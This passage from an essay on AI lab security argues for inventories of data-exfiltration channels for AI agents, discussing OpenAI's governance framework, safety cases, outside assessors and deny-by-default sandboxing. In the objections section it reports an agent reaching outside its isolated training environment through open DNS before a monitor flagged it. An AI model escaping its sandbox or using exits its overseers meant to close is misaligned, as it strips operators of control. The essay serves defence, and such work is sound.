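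The student teams that used STRIDE seemed to miss different threats, which is encouraging for the method, though the study couldn't show which threats outside STRIDE's catalog they all missed. A lab should treat a capture-recapture estimate as a likely minimum. The estimate is most useful when it is high, because a small overlap between the threats found by two teams with the same assignment shows that the list is far from complete.

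### What labs and rules require now

OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* describes how the company meets California's law on frontier AI and the European Union's Code of Practice, a voluntary code that developers can use to show they comply with the EU's AI Act. When OpenAI (2026) published the framework in May, it said its older Preparedness Framework remained the foundation of its approach to the most serious risks.

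Several of the framework's commitments resemble steps in the inventory. OpenAI says it develops threat models and risk scenarios and tests for the threats in them. Before deploying a model, it writes down why the risks are acceptable and the "reasonably foreseeable conditions under which the justification may no longer hold". For models under the EU's rules, it updates its report if new integrations materially increase the risk or a serious incident undermines the justification. It also decides every six months whether to update the reports on its most capable models.

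But the framework covers systemic risks, such as a single incident that causes more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage. A flaw that leaks one company's emails would normally fall far below that. OpenAI organizes the risks by kind of harm (cyberattacks, weapons, manipulation and loss of control) and doesn't list channels in the document. It would be hard to judge whether a new integration materially increases the risk without knowing which channels it opens, so an inventory would help OpenAI meet the commitments it has already made.

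Labs have also begun to write safety cases, which Habli and Morgan define as structured, defensible arguments that a system is acceptably safe to deploy in a given context. The aerospace, nuclear and car industries have long used them. In September 2026, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* said that labs should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier training run that uses reinforcement learning. OpenAI calls full safety cases an aspiration because each new level of AI capability brings complexity that is hard to predict.

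卜's *OpenAI发布AI训练安全准则*, a Chinese news summary of the guidelines, says that someone from another team should look for flaws in the safety case and write a dissenting report, to which the training team must respond. The head of safety and the chief scientist are among the reviewers, and each reviewer can veto the run. If a new security flaw could invalidate the safety case, OpenAI must start a plan for pausing every affected run. The dissenting report would be a good place for a second, independent list of channels.

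Anthropic and OpenAI both have their models look for weaknesses in the environments that contain them. OpenAI has also begun to admit outside assessors. *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, from November 2026, names Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire, which will examine the alignment of OpenAI's models, as well as its safeguards and monitoring. They could produce a more independent list of attack surfaces than two teams at the same company, if their assignment allows them to look beyond OpenAI's existing safeguards.

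### Objections to lists

Lists in this field go out of date quickly. Of the 58 attacks on robots that Liu and colleagues collected, 30 date from the first seven and a half months of 2026, so a catalog finished at the end of 2025 would have missed more than half. OWASP's 2025 list no longer includes "Insecure Plugin Design", the label on the two incidents above. A list of channels should stay current longer than a list of attacks, because many new attacks use old channels. All 58 attacks fit on the same twelve surfaces, though partly because Liu and colleagues already knew of these attacks when they designed the twelve.

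An inventory can also become a form people fill in just to get a product released. Anthropic had a related problem when it overhauled its training environments in spring 2026. It froze changes for about a month, flagged more than 10% of the environments for problems, and required each repaired environment to pass a new review. But human reviewers sometimes dismissed correct warnings as false alarms, and flawed environments stayed in training longer than they should have. A lab could make empty approvals harder by treating a row as blank until it has a test result. Managers could then count tested defenses instead of filled-in rows.

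Nobody can prove that an inventory is complete, so the lab also needs defenses that don't depend on knowing the channel. A fake password is useful here too, because if it turns up anywhere outside, something has leaked, whatever the channel. Monitoring helped in OpenAI's DNS incident even though the isolation had failed. The monitor flagged the agent's behavior within 15 minutes, and a person began to investigate three minutes later. But stopping the job took two and a half hours, which would have been plenty of time for deliberate theft.

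Writing the gaps down also creates a risk, because the inventory would be an excellent guide for an attacker. The lab therefore has to keep the details secret, and customers have to trust that the list exists and that someone acts on it. Outside assessors could read it in confidence and publish how many gaps remain and how old they are, though customers, like attackers, would learn only a little from those figures.

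On balance, these objections are good reasons to distrust an inventory that looks complete, but weaker reasons not to make one. The checks that would have exposed the Cowork upload and the open test environments would have been much less work than the investigations that followed. Both would have required someone to ask what a particular connection allowed.

### Removing channels and denying by default

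A lab can also reduce the number of channels it has to defend. Microsoft advises giving agents the least access they need and rethinking any feature that the team can't defend without unacceptable harm. If the coding agent's lab removed saved notes and closed name lookups, the number of routes for stealing data would fall from 15 to eight. Dropping fine-tuning would remove three more rows from the inventory, including two of the blanks.

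Denying by default goes further by blocking every connection that no one has approved, so a forgotten exit starts out closed. According to OpenAI's framework, its models run in sandboxes that restrict outgoing traffic by default. Anthropic now blocks outgoing traffic from its computing clusters unless someone permits it. It also tells outside testers to keep Anthropic API keys outside the test environment so that a model can't find and use them.

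For network connections, this approach is better than listing because the lab can send every connection through one gate, but it only works if the gate covers everything. OpenAI's training environment was meant to have no internet access, but DNS remained open. OpenAI paused training and evaluation of its most capable models until October 1 and added blocks at two independent layers.

Other channels can't be blocked entirely. An agent can't summarize web pages if it refuses all text from them, and an allowlist doesn't control how long an answer takes. The permitted websites also need their own inventory, since any of them may give a stranger a place to receive data. That list is much shorter than a list of everything on the internet, so a team has a realistic chance of checking it.

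Removing channels makes an agent less useful. Programmers want an agent that remembers their project, installs new software and works with the tools they already have. If a lab removes all of these features, programmers may switch to a competitor's agent with more open channels, or they may connect the missing tools themselves, and the lab's inventory won't include those tools.
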